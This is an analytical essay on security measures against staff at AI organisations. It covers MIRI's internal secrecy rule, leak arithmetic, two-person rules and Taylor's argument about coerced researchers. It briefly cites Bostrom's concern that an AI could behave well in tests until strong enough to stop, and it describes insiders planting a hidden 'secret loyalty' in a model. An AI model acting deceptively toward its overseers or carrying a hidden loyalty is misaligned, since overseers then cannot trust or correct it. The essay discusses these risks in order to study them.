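# Security measures on AI researchers, and whether people acting against their own interests can build safe AI

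## What it means to secure a project against its own staff

Organisations that develop advanced AI restrict what their employees may see, say and change, partly because an employee's interests can differ from the organisation's stated mission. That mission is usually to build AI that is safe and benefits people. Researchers disagree about whether such restrictions help. Some think every serious project needs them, while others doubt that people who work under them can build safe AI at all. One sharp version of this disagreement arose in 2021 over a single rule at a small research institute.

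### The rule at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent many years doing mathematical research on how to make advanced AI act on human values. Jessica Taylor was a researcher there from 2015 to 2017. In October 2021 she published an account of that time, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, on the internet forum LessWrong. CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation with close ties to MIRI. Taylor wrote that in 2017 MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner than before, and that the institute became very secretive. Many of her colleagues worked on secret projects that she learned almost nothing about.

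MIRI told its researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. Taylor heard that this was because a colleague with a secret project might have to admit to having one if asked. Researchers were supposed to describe their work to an executive instead, who would connect people with similar projects. In a follow-up that December, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor named the executive as Nate Soares, who ran the institute.

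She also said that MIRI kept some specific results secret, including mathematics about extortion and about committing in advance to a course of action, and that people around her discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when human-level AI might arrive, saying that open discussion would bring it sooner. Nobody pressed her to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the secrecy depended more on instruction and social expectation than on law.

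MIRI publicly explained its secrecy only after Taylor had left, and the explanation concerns a different boundary, the one between the institute and the outside world. In November 2018, Soares announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* that most of the institute's research would become "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. The news site Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, treated this as a first for a prominent AI research group. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step would at least generate data about its consequences.

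Soares's main worry was that safety research might also help people build more powerful AI. MIRI called its work "deconfusion", the search for concepts that let people think clearly about a problem that still baffles them, and he saw no way to know beforehand what such a concept would make possible. He gave two examples from the history of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower bound in place of a single number, so the user always knows how large the error could be. It makes no computer faster, and if MIRI's results were like that, the institute should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory does not by itself sort pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, but the people who discovered modern machine learning relied on it throughout. If MIRI's results were more like probability theory, wide release might speed up development of the systems the institute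 feared, and it could take years to find out which comparison was right.

Soares also had a psychological reason for keeping research private. Researchers who knew that an idea might prove dangerous shied away from having it, and MIRI found that they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats and in closed rooms. Writing for outsiders also took time, early results were of little use to anyone else, and the institute could decide later which groups should receive which findings. Soares acknowledged substantial drawbacks, including for recruitment and funding.

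The reasons MIRI published in 2018 support keeping research secret from outsiders. They do not explain the rule against asking that Taylor described, which kept research secret between colleagues as well. An organisation can do both, but some of MIRI's reasons favour open discussion inside the institute. Soares counted it as a gain that researchers could now share an insight with colleagues first and worry about its dangers afterwards, before it went any further.

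Accounts by other staff do not settle how the internal secrecy rule worked. Soares replied to Taylor on the forum that he thought she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but he felt she had misconstrued him in a few specific claims, and he remembered regular miscommunication between them. His corrections concern how he had talked about plans for AI, and he did not address the secrecy rule. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, a researcher who joined the institute after the 2018 announcement said MIRI had agreed that the researcher's own agenda was a reasonable exception to nondisclosure. A commenter below that post thought that if everyone on a research programme believed the work should obviously be public, then it should be, without much bureaucracy. Both remarks are about publication, not what colleagues could ask each other. The evidence for the internal rule is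 therefore Taylor's testimony, which is specific and which Soares did not dispute. That is enough to treat the rule as a real case, but not to show how strictly or for how long MIRI applied it.

Many readers commented on the rule in 2021. Some thought it senseless for people with a common goal to hide their work from each other, while others pointed out that military contractors do so every day. Taylor went further, arguing that an institution that makes people act against their values cannot build *friendly AI*, the older term for advanced AI that acts on human values.

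### Insiders and the measures against them

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what managing untrustworthy staff can teach about untrustworthy AI, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The insider exploits, or intends to exploit, access the organisation has given them to something it values. By this definition, most employees are never insiders.

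A wider definition of *insider* suits AI organisations better, covering anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, information or decisions. At an AI company, this includes both the contractor who labels training data and the chief executive. *Insider risk* is the chance that such a person causes harm through that access, whether intentionally, carelessly or under pressure. For example, a researcher who leaves for a competitor might take the training code. The wider definition is useful because a company has to write its rules before it knows who will betray it, and because an employee who is tricked or blackmailed can expose the same file as one who steals it.

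An insider at an AI company could do roughly four kinds of harm. They could leak research to a rival, a government or the public. They could take the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which would let whoever holds them run the model without the company's permission or safeguards. An insider who helps train a model could alter how it behaves, for instance by giving it a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve the interests of a particular person or group. Finally, an insider could misdirect the project by steering it towards the wrong research, playing down a bad test result or pushing through a decision that serves someone's private interests.

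Misdirection is the hardest of these to guard against, since the person who does it may never open a forbidden file. Senior people are also best placed to do it. The arrangement Taylor described, whatever the intentions behind it, shows how a senior person can be in that position. Researchers knew less about each other's projects, and the executive who connected them knew more than any of them.

Insiders have advantages that outside attackers lack. Martin and Mercer observe that insiders have their colleagues' trust, legitimate access and an understanding of the security arrangements, and that some have authority over other staff. Insiders also tend to pick up more access than their role gave them. Martin and Mercer consider the most dangerous insiders to be those recruited and directed by a capable outside power, such as a hostile state. Most known insiders had no hostile plans when they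 joined the organisation and turned to harmful conduct later.

These patterns help explain the standard measures. *Least privilege* gives each person only the access their task requires. An engineer who builds an AI company's chat application, for example, can send questions to the model but cannot copy its weights. *Compartmentalisation* divides information so that people see only the parts they need to know. The team that cleans the training data does not learn the design of the next model. A *two-person rule* requires a second person to approve any sensitive action, so an engineer who wants to change the code that trains a model has to wait until a colleague has read and approved the change. *Vetting* means checking a person's background and conduct, both before they get access and while they have it. The company looks into an applicant's work history and financial ties before it gives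 them access to the weights, and repeats the checks in later years. If most insiders who become a threat do so after they are hired, the later checks matter at least as much as the first.

Vetting is the only one of the four measures that examines the person. The other three apply equally to loyal staff and spies, which is part of their appeal to defenders and one of the things critics find insulting.

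MIRI's rule was an odd form of compartmentalisation. Ordinary compartmentalisation hides the content of a project, but this rule, Taylor argued, hid only the fact that a given colleague had a secret project. MIRI did not publicise the rule, and the public learned of it from a former employee about four years later. The AI company Conjecture handled the same problem more openly by publishing its *Internal Infohazard Policy*. An infohazard is information that can do harm when it spreads. One reason Conjecture gave for publishing was accountability, since outsiders could then blame the company if it broke its own principle. The policy document, *Information Hazard Policy*, covers employees, interns and collaborators. It applies only to information about the capabilities of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, and expressly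 excludes information that would merely embarrass the company.

### Interests, values and the principal-agent problem

All these measures respond to what economists call the *principal-agent problem*. One party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act on its behalf, but the agent has different interests and knows more about their own character and what they do. Suppose an AI company's board wants a thorough safety test before a release, but the researcher in charge will earn a bonus if the release comes out on time. The researcher knows which tests the team skipped, but the board may not, because it sees only a report.

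An agent is hard to supervise when it has both private knowledge and different interests from its principal. Without the private knowledge, supervision would be easy, and without the different interests, it would be unnecessary. The problem is bad in research because the value of research is so hard to observe. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI repeated a colleague's joke that wages are for people who can prove the value of their work within an hour, and that this was why the colleague drew a salary. MIRI also asked donors to let it try many unusual things without exhaustively justifying each one. Here MIRI is the agent and its donors are the principals. The same problem occurs at every level of an organisation. Researchers act for managers, managers for a board, and the board for funders or the public, so an executive who guards against the researchers is also someone else's agent.

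A person's *interests* are what would benefit them, as they see it, such as pay, career, standing and survival. Their *values* are what they care about, which can include the good of strangers, so the two can conflict. A researcher who reports a dangerous flaw and loses a promotion over it has acted on their values and against their interests.

A crude model shows how the two enter into the same decision. Let *G* be what an engineer would gain by selling a model's weights, *p* the chance that the company finds out, and *L* what the engineer would lose in that case. Someone who weighs only their own interests will sell if

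*G* > *p* × *L*.

Put the gain at 100, the chance of discovery at one in ten and the loss at 500. The expected loss is 50, and the engineer sells. If better monitoring raises the chance of discovery to one in four, the expected loss becomes 125 and the sale no longer pays. Now add values. Let *H* be the harm that the engineer thinks the sale would do to other people, and *w* the weight the engineer gives to it. The condition for selling becomes

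*G* > *p* × *L* + *w* × *H*.

If the last term comes to 60, the engineer refuses even under the old, weak monitoring, because 50 and 60 together exceed 100. Real people do not calculate like this, and no company could measure *w*. But the model shows why an employer who sees only that the weights have not leaked cannot tell whether fear or conscience held staff back. It also shows that an employee's values can work against the mission. An employee who is convinced that a leak would do good will count *H* as negative, and then the more that employee cares about other people, the stronger the reason to leak.

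### Being made to, and choosing to

People can act against their own interests in two quite different ways, and Taylor's years at MIRI include an example of each. When she finished her master's degree at Stanford, she had offers from Google and MIRI. She chose MIRI, knowing it meant a pay cut, because she thought its problem was more important for the world. She also expected good company and interesting mathematics, so the choice wasn't purely a sacrifice, but she freely accepted a real financial loss. Soares later told applicants that MIRI could probably pay people with the right skills what they needed, but warned that work on major global risks was unlikely to be the most pleasant or relaxing choice open to them. In 2018, MIRI described working there as "a pretty terrible deal if all you wanted was a job". In this argument, an *altruistic researcher* is someone who sacrifices some of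 their own interests to work for the good of others.

In Taylor's case, the rule against asking colleagues about their work came from the institute about two years after she joined. She disagreed with the institute's security policies.

An organisation can make people act against their interests by rules, pay or pressure. Pay is the least obvious of the three, because a bonus for unwelcome work may leave the employee better off on balance. But the employee would not do the work without the bonus, so the motive still comes from the employer. Someone who chose the sacrifice would carry on without the rules, pay or pressure, unlike someone who was made to comply. Many cases are mixed, since a person can join out of altruism and agree in advance to strict rules as part of the work.

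Constraints can also affect a person's interests and values differently. A lock that keeps an engineer from selling the weights in a weak moment frustrates the engineer's interests at that moment, but may well serve values the engineer holds the rest of the time. A rule that keeps a researcher from warning colleagues about a danger frustrates the researcher's values. Participants in the 2021 discussion moved between organisations that push people to act against their *interests* and Taylor's claim about people who act against their *values*, but an argument that holds for one may not hold for the other.

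People in this debate take four broad positions. Some think an AI project should constrain everyone who works on it, because nobody can reliably predict whose interests will conflict with the mission. Critics hold that a project that forces its staff to act against their own interests cannot produce AI that serves human values. Others worry most about the project's leaders, who write the rules and have the widest access, so they want someone outside the organisation to have the power to check those leaders. Still others would rather rely on altruistic researchers, who serve the mission even against their own interests because they care about the outcome.

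## The case for constraining everyone

People can want rules for all staff without thinking that any of them are dishonest, because honest people fail too. A commenter made this point on Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*.

### Anyone can fail

Zack Davis commented that secrecy between colleagues seemed "nuts" to him. He agreed that clever ideas about building AGI should stay off the public internet, but he hoped that MIRI's researchers understood the danger. If they did, he argued, MIRI should want them to be as productive as possible, which meant letting them talk to each other without a manager's permission.

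The other commenter replied that everybody has some chance of letting a secret out, so secrecy doesn't work by sorting people into good ones who get every secret and bad ones who get none. Lowering that chance gets much harder as it nears zero, so an organisation should look for trustworthy people, accept that each of them may still fail, and ask them to share only what others need for their work. Someone who does fail, perhaps just by leaving a laptop on a train or speaking carelessly to a friend at another company, can then give away only part of what the organisation knows.

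The same commenter pointed out that ordinary organisations already work this way. They limit who can read staff complaints, future budgets and, in listed companies, profit estimates before the quarterly report. Good practice in computer security also separates the right to read a file from the right to change or delete it. Few people take such limits personally. They would probably mind much more if access were a reward for being trusted, and the commenter thought that seeing it as one makes standard precautions very hard to introduce. That is a good reason to apply the rules to everyone. A company that restricts only the people it suspects is in effect accusing them, and it will often suspect the wrong ones.

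Davis thanked the commenter and said he had written as someone often frustrated by speech restrictions, and had not thought very carefully about how to design an organisation.

Someone else in the discussion compared MIRI's rules with classified government work. Staff need extensive background checks, and even with a clearance they may discuss a secret only with people who need to know it, in a secure area. Members of one small group may have projects they cannot mention to each other. Some projects are so secret that staff cannot admit they exist, and staff may not say certain pairs of harmless words together. This commenter did not know how MIRI applied its rules or whether its information deserved protection, and claimed only that such rules can be reasonable if carried out properly.

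Taylor disagreed, answering that MIRI could have let researchers say they had a secret project without saying which one, and that this would have been better in every respect. One reply in the thread suggests a reason to hide even that much, which is that intelligence agencies would break in and take everything if they learned that MIRI had a project it expected to produce AGI within a year or two. But the same commenter doubted that MIRI could build AGI before a company like DeepMind, especially if its researchers didn't talk to each other. Taylor's point seems right for most projects. Everyone can fail, and that is a reason to limit access, but it does not show that a particular limit is well designed.

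### How much a shorter list helps

Suppose that 500 people at an AI company know how its next model works, and that each has a 0.2% chance of leaking this in any given year, by accident or on purpose. These are very reliable people, since one of them would on average go 500 years without a leak. Suppose also that the leaks are independent, so that one person's leak makes another's neither more nor less likely. The chance that all 500 keep the secret for a year is then 0.998 multiplied by itself 500 times, and the chance of at least one leak is

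1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%. If only 25 people know the secret, the chance is

1 − 0.998²⁵ ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. To get the same result with all 500, the company would have to make each of them twenty times as reliable. No method of vetting can promise that, but the company can decide how many people it tells. Even a short list only buys time, because over ten years the chance of a leak among the 25 rises to about 39%.

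The 0.2% is an invented figure. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate a real one to find out whether a huge conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, could stay hidden. He used three secrets that insiders had exposed: the US National Security Agency (NSA) mass surveillance programme PRISM; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and worked backwards from the number of people and years involved. He counted accidental leaks as well as deliberate ones. In a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, he gave each conspirator a "minuscule but non-zero chance" of revealing the secret, which is close to what the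 commenter had in mind.

Grimes's estimates of the chance that a person will leak a secret in a given year run from about 4 in a million to about 2.5 in 10,000. Even the highest is about an eighth of 0.2%. At that highest rate, a group of 500 people would have roughly an 11% or 12% chance of a leak in a year. At the lowest rate, Grimes calculated that about 500 people could keep a secret for 25 years with no more than a 5% chance of exposure. If the lowest rate were correct, an AI company would have much less reason to hide things from its own staff.

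But Grimes deliberately chose numbers that made people look good at keeping secrets. He counted all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing about PRISM, though far fewer probably did. For the FBI he counted 500 forensic staff because the whistle-blower had exposed problems across the whole department, but only 28 analysts did the notorious hair comparisons. If 28 is the right number, the same method gives a leak rate of about 0.4% per person per year, twice the invented figure.

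Other features of the data could make the estimates too high. Grimes used only secrets that came out, and he acknowledged that this might bias the result. All three secrets also involved conduct that an insider thought wrong, which gave them a reason to speak. The design of a model may give nobody such a reason. So 0.2% is a possible rate, but nobody knows whether it is typical of AI companies. The advice to keep the list short depends less on the exact rate. Grimes thought that lasting conspiracies probably stay secret more because they have few members than because those members are unusually discreet.

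Grimes later corrected his formula for groups that change in size, because the original version allowed the chance of exposure to fall as conspirators died. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) explains that the chance that a secret has come out by a given date can only rise. If a company cuts its access list next year, that does not undo earlier leaks, and former staff still know what they learned.

Assuming that people leak independently can also make large groups look worse than they are. Suppose nobody leaks in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a scandal angers the whole staff and raises each person's chance to 2%. Each person's average is still 0.2% a year, but the average yearly chance of at least one leak among 500 people is about 10% instead of 63%, because the leaks are concentrated in the bad years. With 25 people it is about 4%. The shorter list still helps, but far less than it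 would if leaks were independent, and the company might gain more by preventing the scandal.

### When a second person helps

A two-person rule deals with actions instead of knowledge, and here adding a person lowers the risk. Suppose an engineer has a 0.2% chance in a given year of trying to put a secret loyalty into a model. A colleague has to approve the change, and has the same chance of being willing to go along with it. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is

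0.002 × 0.002 = 0.000004,

which is one in 250,000, compared with one in 500 for the engineer alone.

That number leaves out honest reviewers who miss the problem. If they overlook one in five well-hidden changes, the chance of a bad change getting through is about one in 2,500. The rule still makes that five times less likely, but most of its benefit is gone. A reviewer who doesn't understand the code, or has forty other changes to approve that day, adds even less protection.

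Without independence, the calculation has to use a different second number. Call the engineer's failure *A* and the colleague's failure *B*. The chance of both is

*P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* given *A*),

where the last term is the chance that the colleague goes along once the engineer has decided to act. Only if the failures are independent is this still 0.002. If it is three in ten, the chance of both is 0.0006, or about one in 1,700, and the second person has made the company only about three times safer.

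Shared motives can easily raise the second number that much. Two researchers who believe their company is about to do something terrible may both decide they ought to leak the weights, and each will find the other's reasons convincing. Friendship has a similar effect, because a friend may approve a change without reading it, and the engineer knows whom it is safe to ask. A common boss can remove the protection altogether. If an executive tells both people to make the change and both depend on that executive for their jobs, both signatures reflect the executive's decision.

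Who picks the second person also matters. If 500 independent people each have a 0.2% chance of being willing to do harm in a given year, there is about a 26% chance that at least two are willing in the same year. If those two can find each other, and one can choose the other as reviewer, the figure of one in 250,000 greatly understates the risk. With 25 people, the chance that at least two are willing is only about 0.1%. So the company should assign reviewers itself, choose them from a different team with a different manager, and limit how many people can make or approve sensitive changes. Even then, colleagues who read the same news and own shares in the same company will never be fully independent.

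A two-person rule requires an engineer to get approval before copying a file, but it cannot stop the engineer from describing the file's contents to a journalist. Defenders of constraints therefore also want to limit what people know.

### Who gets access, and when the rules begin

Even with short lists and assigned reviewers, an organisation must decide whom to include. One participant in the 2021 discussion thought it very hard to build an organisation in which everyone trusts everyone else, or to hire only people whom all the others would trust. The alternative is to have tiers, in which researchers might all trust each other, trust only the engineers they work with, and share no secrets with operations staff. The organisation would then need only one researcher to trust an engineer before hiring them. Another participant added that interns usually get less scrutiny than employees, and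 that operations staff probably don't need the technical details.

Tiers let an organisation grow without lowering its standards for the most sensitive work or applying those standards to every job, though they do little about failures at the top. The person who proposed them still thought, on balance, that MIRI should probably be open internally, so that what people learned depended on their time and interest rather than their clearance.

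One commenter suggested, as the best case for MIRI's policy, that an organisation should adopt secrecy rules before it has a dangerous secret, so that it has time to find and fix their faults. By the time it realises that it has such a secret, it may be too late to introduce rules, or risky to try. Staff may already have discussed the idea over lunch, and a sudden silence would reveal that something important had happened.

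This fits with Soares's later writing about MIRI's research, where he expected that it could take years to learn whether a result was dangerous. *Balancing Security Mindset with Collaborative Research* also starts from the difficulty of telling dangerous ideas from useless ones, and finds no answer except need-to-know rules, despite the "massive damage" they do to collaboration. When Conjecture published its policy, it noted that few of the many forum posts about dangerous information had tried to turn the discussion into rules an organisation could follow.

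Another argument for broad rules is that they are easier to follow. One commenter had the impression that many MIRI researchers preferred to say little because it was easier than keeping track of exactly what they were allowed to say. Taylor replied that the policy was mandatory. They may both be right, since the researchers could have preferred a policy that they were also required to follow.

The argument for early rules could justify too much, because almost any research group might one day discover something dangerous. It supports writing the rules, testing them and deciding who will enforce them more convincingly than it supports hiding all work from the first day. An organisation that expects a dangerous result soon has a better case for full secrecy, and in 2017 MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner than they had before.

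### Bostrom's two problems

The commenters mostly worried about leaks. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is about AI that far exceeds human abilities, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a worse possibility: the people building such a system might secretly make it serve themselves. The sponsor who pays for the system has to make sure that the builders act in the sponsor's interest. Bostrom called this the first principal-agent problem. His sponsor could be anyone from a single rich person to humanity as a whole.

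Bostrom suggested careful background checks on key staff, a good version-control system, and intensive oversight by several independent monitors and auditors. Version control records every change to a program, with its author and date, so that others can trace and undo it. It does not stop a disloyal engineer, but it makes sabotage harder to hide. The arithmetic of the two-person rule shows why the monitors need to be independent as well as numerous, since five auditors who report to the same executive may protect little better than one.

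His list does not include pay. A summary of the book published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, mentions the classic business remedy of paying managers in company stock so that they want what the shareholders want. That may work when the shareholders are the principal, but if the principal is the public, stock could make matters worse by giving staff a reason to favour whatever raises the share price.

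Bostrom thought that standard management methods apply to disloyal engineers because similar problems are everywhere in economic and political life, and people have found many ways to deal with them. A disloyal engineer is about as clever as the auditors, can lose a job or go to prison, and needs other people's cooperation for most large plans.

He contrasted this with the *control problem*, in which the people on the project are the principal and the AI is the agent. He thought developers would need new techniques for this problem. They could not trust a system just because it behaved well in tests, since a clever enough AI might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop. They also could not rely on the threat of punishment, because laws and fines cannot restrain something more powerful than everyone else.

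Some writers think this contrast is too sharp. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, imagined a twelve-year-old monarch who must choose people to run a kingdom, and doubted that the child would do worse with cleverer agents. He argued that anyone who thinks AI is radically different from the many agents economists have studied should have to show why. The forum post *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* responded to his challenge by examining what economists' models imply about Bostrom's scenario and why they are hard to apply to AI. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, analyses AI systems that already carry out tasks for people, using the economics and the law of agency, and considers both robust frameworks for many of the risks. Bostrom's claim is about far more capable systems, so Kolt could be right about current agents and Bostrom about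 later ones. The case for constraining staff requires only that ordinary methods can restrain human employees, which none of these writers denies.

But the connection between the two problems makes disloyal developers more dangerous at an AI company than at a bank. A bank employee who steals money still has to fear the police, but someone who secretly gained control of a superintelligent system might not, because the system's power would protect them. Ordinary methods would work on that person only until they succeeded, so checks have to be in place while developers are still building the system. Bostrom also warned that projects may skimp on safeguards just when they matter most. He expected such measures to cost money, make hiring harder and discourage independent thought, and a project with a tight budget or a close rival would be tempted to do without them.

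### What follows for staff and for the AI

A person can accept all this without having a low opinion of AI researchers. In the example of 500 people, there is one leak in an average year, and it may be accidental. The commenter who answered Davis wanted organisations to hire trustworthy people first and then limit what each of them could give away. Short lists and second signatures would not protect the project if the typical employee were a spy, because almost any two employees would be willing to collude.

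Constraints on staff do not make the AI itself safe. Even if every employee were loyal, every change had an honest reviewer and no secret ever leaked, the system might still not do what its builders intended, because they had not solved the control problem. The measures also do not restrain the sponsor. They make it harder for a researcher to turn the system to private ends, but they also make it harder for a researcher to stop a sponsor who wants something harmful.

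## The objection that constrained researchers cannot build safe AI

Commenters who defended MIRI's rule in 2021 pointed out that armies and companies have similar rules. Taylor thought this comparison counted against the rule. She argued that if ordinary organisations control people to make them serve goals they do not share, a project that copies those organisations will fail to build AI that acts on what people really value.

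### Taylor's argument

Taylor took her starting point from Davis. He had said that routing information through a designated manager makes sense for a government or corporation that wants people to serve it against their own interests, and that he had not thought MIRI worked that way. She developed this over several comments into an argument with roughly these steps:

1. Mainstream organisations make people act against their own interests.
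2. Friendly AI must act on what people actually value, and not on a false approximation of it.
3. What people actually value shows itself only when they are free to act on it.
4. So an institution that coerces its researchers cannot build friendly AI.

The third step relies on what economists call *revealed preference*, the idea that people's choices show what they want. Taylor contrasted these choices with goals specified in advance.

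Another participant restated the argument slightly differently. In this version, mainstream organisations make people act against their own *values*, and only agents who act on human values can develop an AI that does so. The argument concludes that mainstream organisations act against human values and therefore cannot develop friendly AI. The participant said this conclusion did not seem to follow at all and thought they might have misread Taylor, but she confirmed that the restatement was what she meant.

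Taylor gave the example of an institution in which everyone has to pursue a goal *U* that a committee designed. Unless the committee can reliably find out what people value, *U* will differ from it, and nobody in the institution will be pursuing what people value. She compared the result to a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because that is its only goal. If the committee decides that a good future contains long lives and little pain but forgets about friendship, a researcher whose job is to serve *U* has no reason to mention the gap, even if they notice it.

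The committee could try to avoid this problem by setting *U* to "build friendly AI". Taylor thought this would not help, because "friendly AI" is only a label until the project helps somebody get something they want. The participant said the belief now made more sense, but still disagreed.

The objection to the argument's logic was a good one, because an organisation can make some people act against their values without acting against human values in general. For example, a hospital that makes a tired surgeon stay for an emergency frustrates the surgeon but serves the patient. Even if only free people reveal their values, those people need not be the researchers. A project could coerce its staff and learn about human values from everyone else.

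Taylor needs a further premise to close this gap. It could be that people cannot build an AI that serves human values unless they are acting on such values themselves. Or it could be that the project learns what people value from its own researchers, so pressure on them corrupts what it learns. Her comments in the thread suggest both premises, and she says more about each in an essay she wrote soon afterwards on selfishness and AI alignment.

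### Whose values, and who misreports them

In the essay, Taylor imagines aliens who want to find out what humans value. They could study individual people, or they could study what people have produced together, such as legal codes, religious laws and the technical rules of the internet. Taylor thinks they would learn far more from the individuals. For example, one internet rule requires a computer to answer a connection request with a particular kind of message. This makes communication possible but reveals very little about what anybody cares about. Collective rules mostly let people with different aims get along, so the rules do not need to contain those aims.

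She also distrusts talk of the common good. If everyone says they want the common good, and the common good is an average of what everyone says they want, the definition is mostly circular. The common good may then bear little resemblance to anything a person originally wanted.

Taylor points out that what "my values" refers to depends on who is speaking, as with "I" and "here". She thinks "human values" works in a similar way. If octopuses had been the first to build computers, their researchers would be worrying about octopus values. A researcher has to work out what the phrase refers to by looking at actual people, and the researcher is one of them.

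Taylor uses the term *preference falsification* for reporting preferences that one does not have, usually under social pressure. Her extreme case is the end of George Orwell's novel *1984*, where the hero declares after torture that he loves Big Brother, and nobody can learn what he wants from anything he says afterward. Her everyday cases include people who claim not to mind which restaurant they go to and pupils who learn to write what pleases the teacher.

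Professed altruism is one of Taylor's warning signs. A brain makes a person hungry when their own body needs food, not when someone else's does, so at least some of what anyone wants for its own sake is selfish. People who claim to want only the good of others are therefore usually leaving out some of their own values. If they use themselves as a model of what humans want, they will leave the same values out of the AI. Such a system might treat a person's wish for comfort or recognition as a fault to correct. Taylor also doubted that researchers who give no weight to their own welfare would really give weight to anyone else's.

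Taylor then asks whether people who deeply falsify their preferences could build an aligned AI, and answers "probably not", which is weaker than the "can't" she used in the thread. She also allows for an organisation in which some people misreport their values, provided everyone can tell who they are. She thinks the work has to start from at least one person's actual values, and that someone who plans from their own values has to take part, especially in deciding how the project defines human values. So even on her theory, a project could constrain many of its staff and still succeed.

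One commenter asked whether a person who misreports one preference must be misreporting all of them, so that somebody who says something politically correct must also be lying about liking chocolate. Taylor answered that one false report tends to require others, and that this affects many values but perhaps not all. Another commenter asked why someone who falsifies only some preferences couldn't still build friendly AI from the rest. Her reply was mainly about how people balance short-term and long-term wants, and it didn't settle the question. The question matters because hardly anyone at any institution reports every preference truthfully.

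The theory also makes it less clear what lifting a security rule would achieve. Taylor attributes preference falsification to schooling, culture and the wish to please authority, and repeats an acquaintance's guess that most adults radically falsify their preferences. If that is roughly right, a laboratory with no internal secrets would still employ mostly people who misreport what they want.

### Whether a secrecy rule coerces anyone's values

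The first step of the argument is easy to defend if it is about *interests*, as Davis's remark was. Taylor also accepted the version about *values*, which is harder to defend because a lock that works against an engineer's interests may still serve the engineer's values.

The essay gives Taylor an answer to this. If selfish wants are part of a person's values, then making people act against their interests always makes them act against some of their values too. But so does every promise and every early alarm. Taylor objects to the pretence that nobody has given anything up, not to trade-offs as such. When a commenter asked how people could balance their short-term and long-term wants without falsifying either, she said that it has to be clear which of the two an action serves, and that the long-term wants must not simply overwrite the short-term ones. A researcher who says "I would love to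 discuss this with you, but I have agreed not to" is being honest about the constraint.

Taylor's own account of good rules supports the same conclusion. A commenter asked how an AI could serve both players in a chess game, since each wants the other to lose. Taylor replied that chess players want a game played by the rules and, within those rules, want to win. She thought people could likewise pursue partly selfish aims under laws they also want. Many researchers could want a security rule in the same way. Someone who fears that a careless leak would get people killed has a reason to want limits on everyone's access, including their own.

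However, a person has to know roughly what a rule is for to want it in this sense. Taylor complained in *Occupational Infohazards* that MIRI's security practices hid the information staff needed to judge whether the practices were necessary. Complete openness would defeat the purpose of a secrecy rule, but an institution can explain what kind of danger it has in mind, or let a few trusted colleagues examine the details on behalf of the rest, so that staff don't have to obey on faith.

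Taylor drew a harsher conclusion from the rule against asking colleagues about their work. She thought the rule was clearly worse than letting people say they had a secret project, so she inferred that it served some other motive, such as controlling people by isolating them. She added that this motive need not belong to any one person and could spread as people copied each other. This inference is weak, because small organisations often adopt clumsy rules when nobody has thought of a better one, and MIRI had become secretive in a hurry.

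Her testimony about pressure on opinions is more troubling. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she reports that people tried hard to persuade her that AGI was coming soon, and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI even in the abstract. For a long time she felt intense guilt about writing anything even mildly critical of the institutions around her. She also suspected that MIRI would not have hired her if she had been the type to trust her own judgement over the organisation's. This is one person's account, and sincere persuasion can feel like coercion to a colleague. But if it is accurate, the pressure affected what she believed and was willing to say, unlike a limit on access to files. An institution could drop every security rule and still put this kind of pressure on its staff.

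### Whether people can build what they do not want

The argument about motive does not depend on the project learning about human values from its own staff. In Taylor's words, "If you don't want it, it's not a friendly AI." She thinks friendly AI requires complex research that starts from the researchers' real values, and that people cannot do such research while falsifying those values.

As a general claim about skilled work, the objection is false. An atheist architect can design a good church, and a lawyer can draft a sound will for a client they dislike. Pay or pride in their craft is enough to motivate them. But the priest knows what the church is for and can spot mistakes in the plans and ask for changes, so the architect's feelings about worship hardly matter.

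Research on advanced AI is different because nobody can yet write down fully what such a system should do, and, as Bostrom warned, a clever system might behave well in tests and badly later. Much then depends on whether researchers notice problems that nobody asked them to look for. A researcher who wants the system to be safe will keep worrying about an odd result after the report looks finished, when someone who wants only to satisfy a manager could stop.

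Taylor describes how researchers can drift from the second state into the first. They begin with ordinary wants, learn to give more weight to the ones about the long term and the common good, and conclude that AI alignment matters. Since they don't understand the problem well, they copy other people's idea of good research. By then the work is no longer connected to anything they wanted. She writes that she herself was only pretending to try to solve the problem as long as she did the research to avoid being, or looking like, a bad person. She thought pretending might be enough for a much easier problem. She also thought that a project whose members really wanted the result could have an advantage over its rivals, since its members would try harder to make the system work.

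This is a believable account of how research goes wrong, and academics in many fields will recognise it. It gives organisations a strong reason to hire people who care about the result and to avoid making them care less. But it does not show that constrained researchers cannot build safe AI. A researcher can want both a safe system and a promotion, and do excellent work for both reasons. A colleague with better motives can find an error that a careerist missed. A person can also want the result very much and still accept security measures. It would take experiments to establish whether control weakens people's motivation.

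### Judgements given under pressure

Taylor's claim about evidence is stronger, because developers do train AI models on human judgements. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) finds that the dominant approach in both the theory and practice of alignment defines human values in terms of preferences, sometimes under the names "reward" or "utility".

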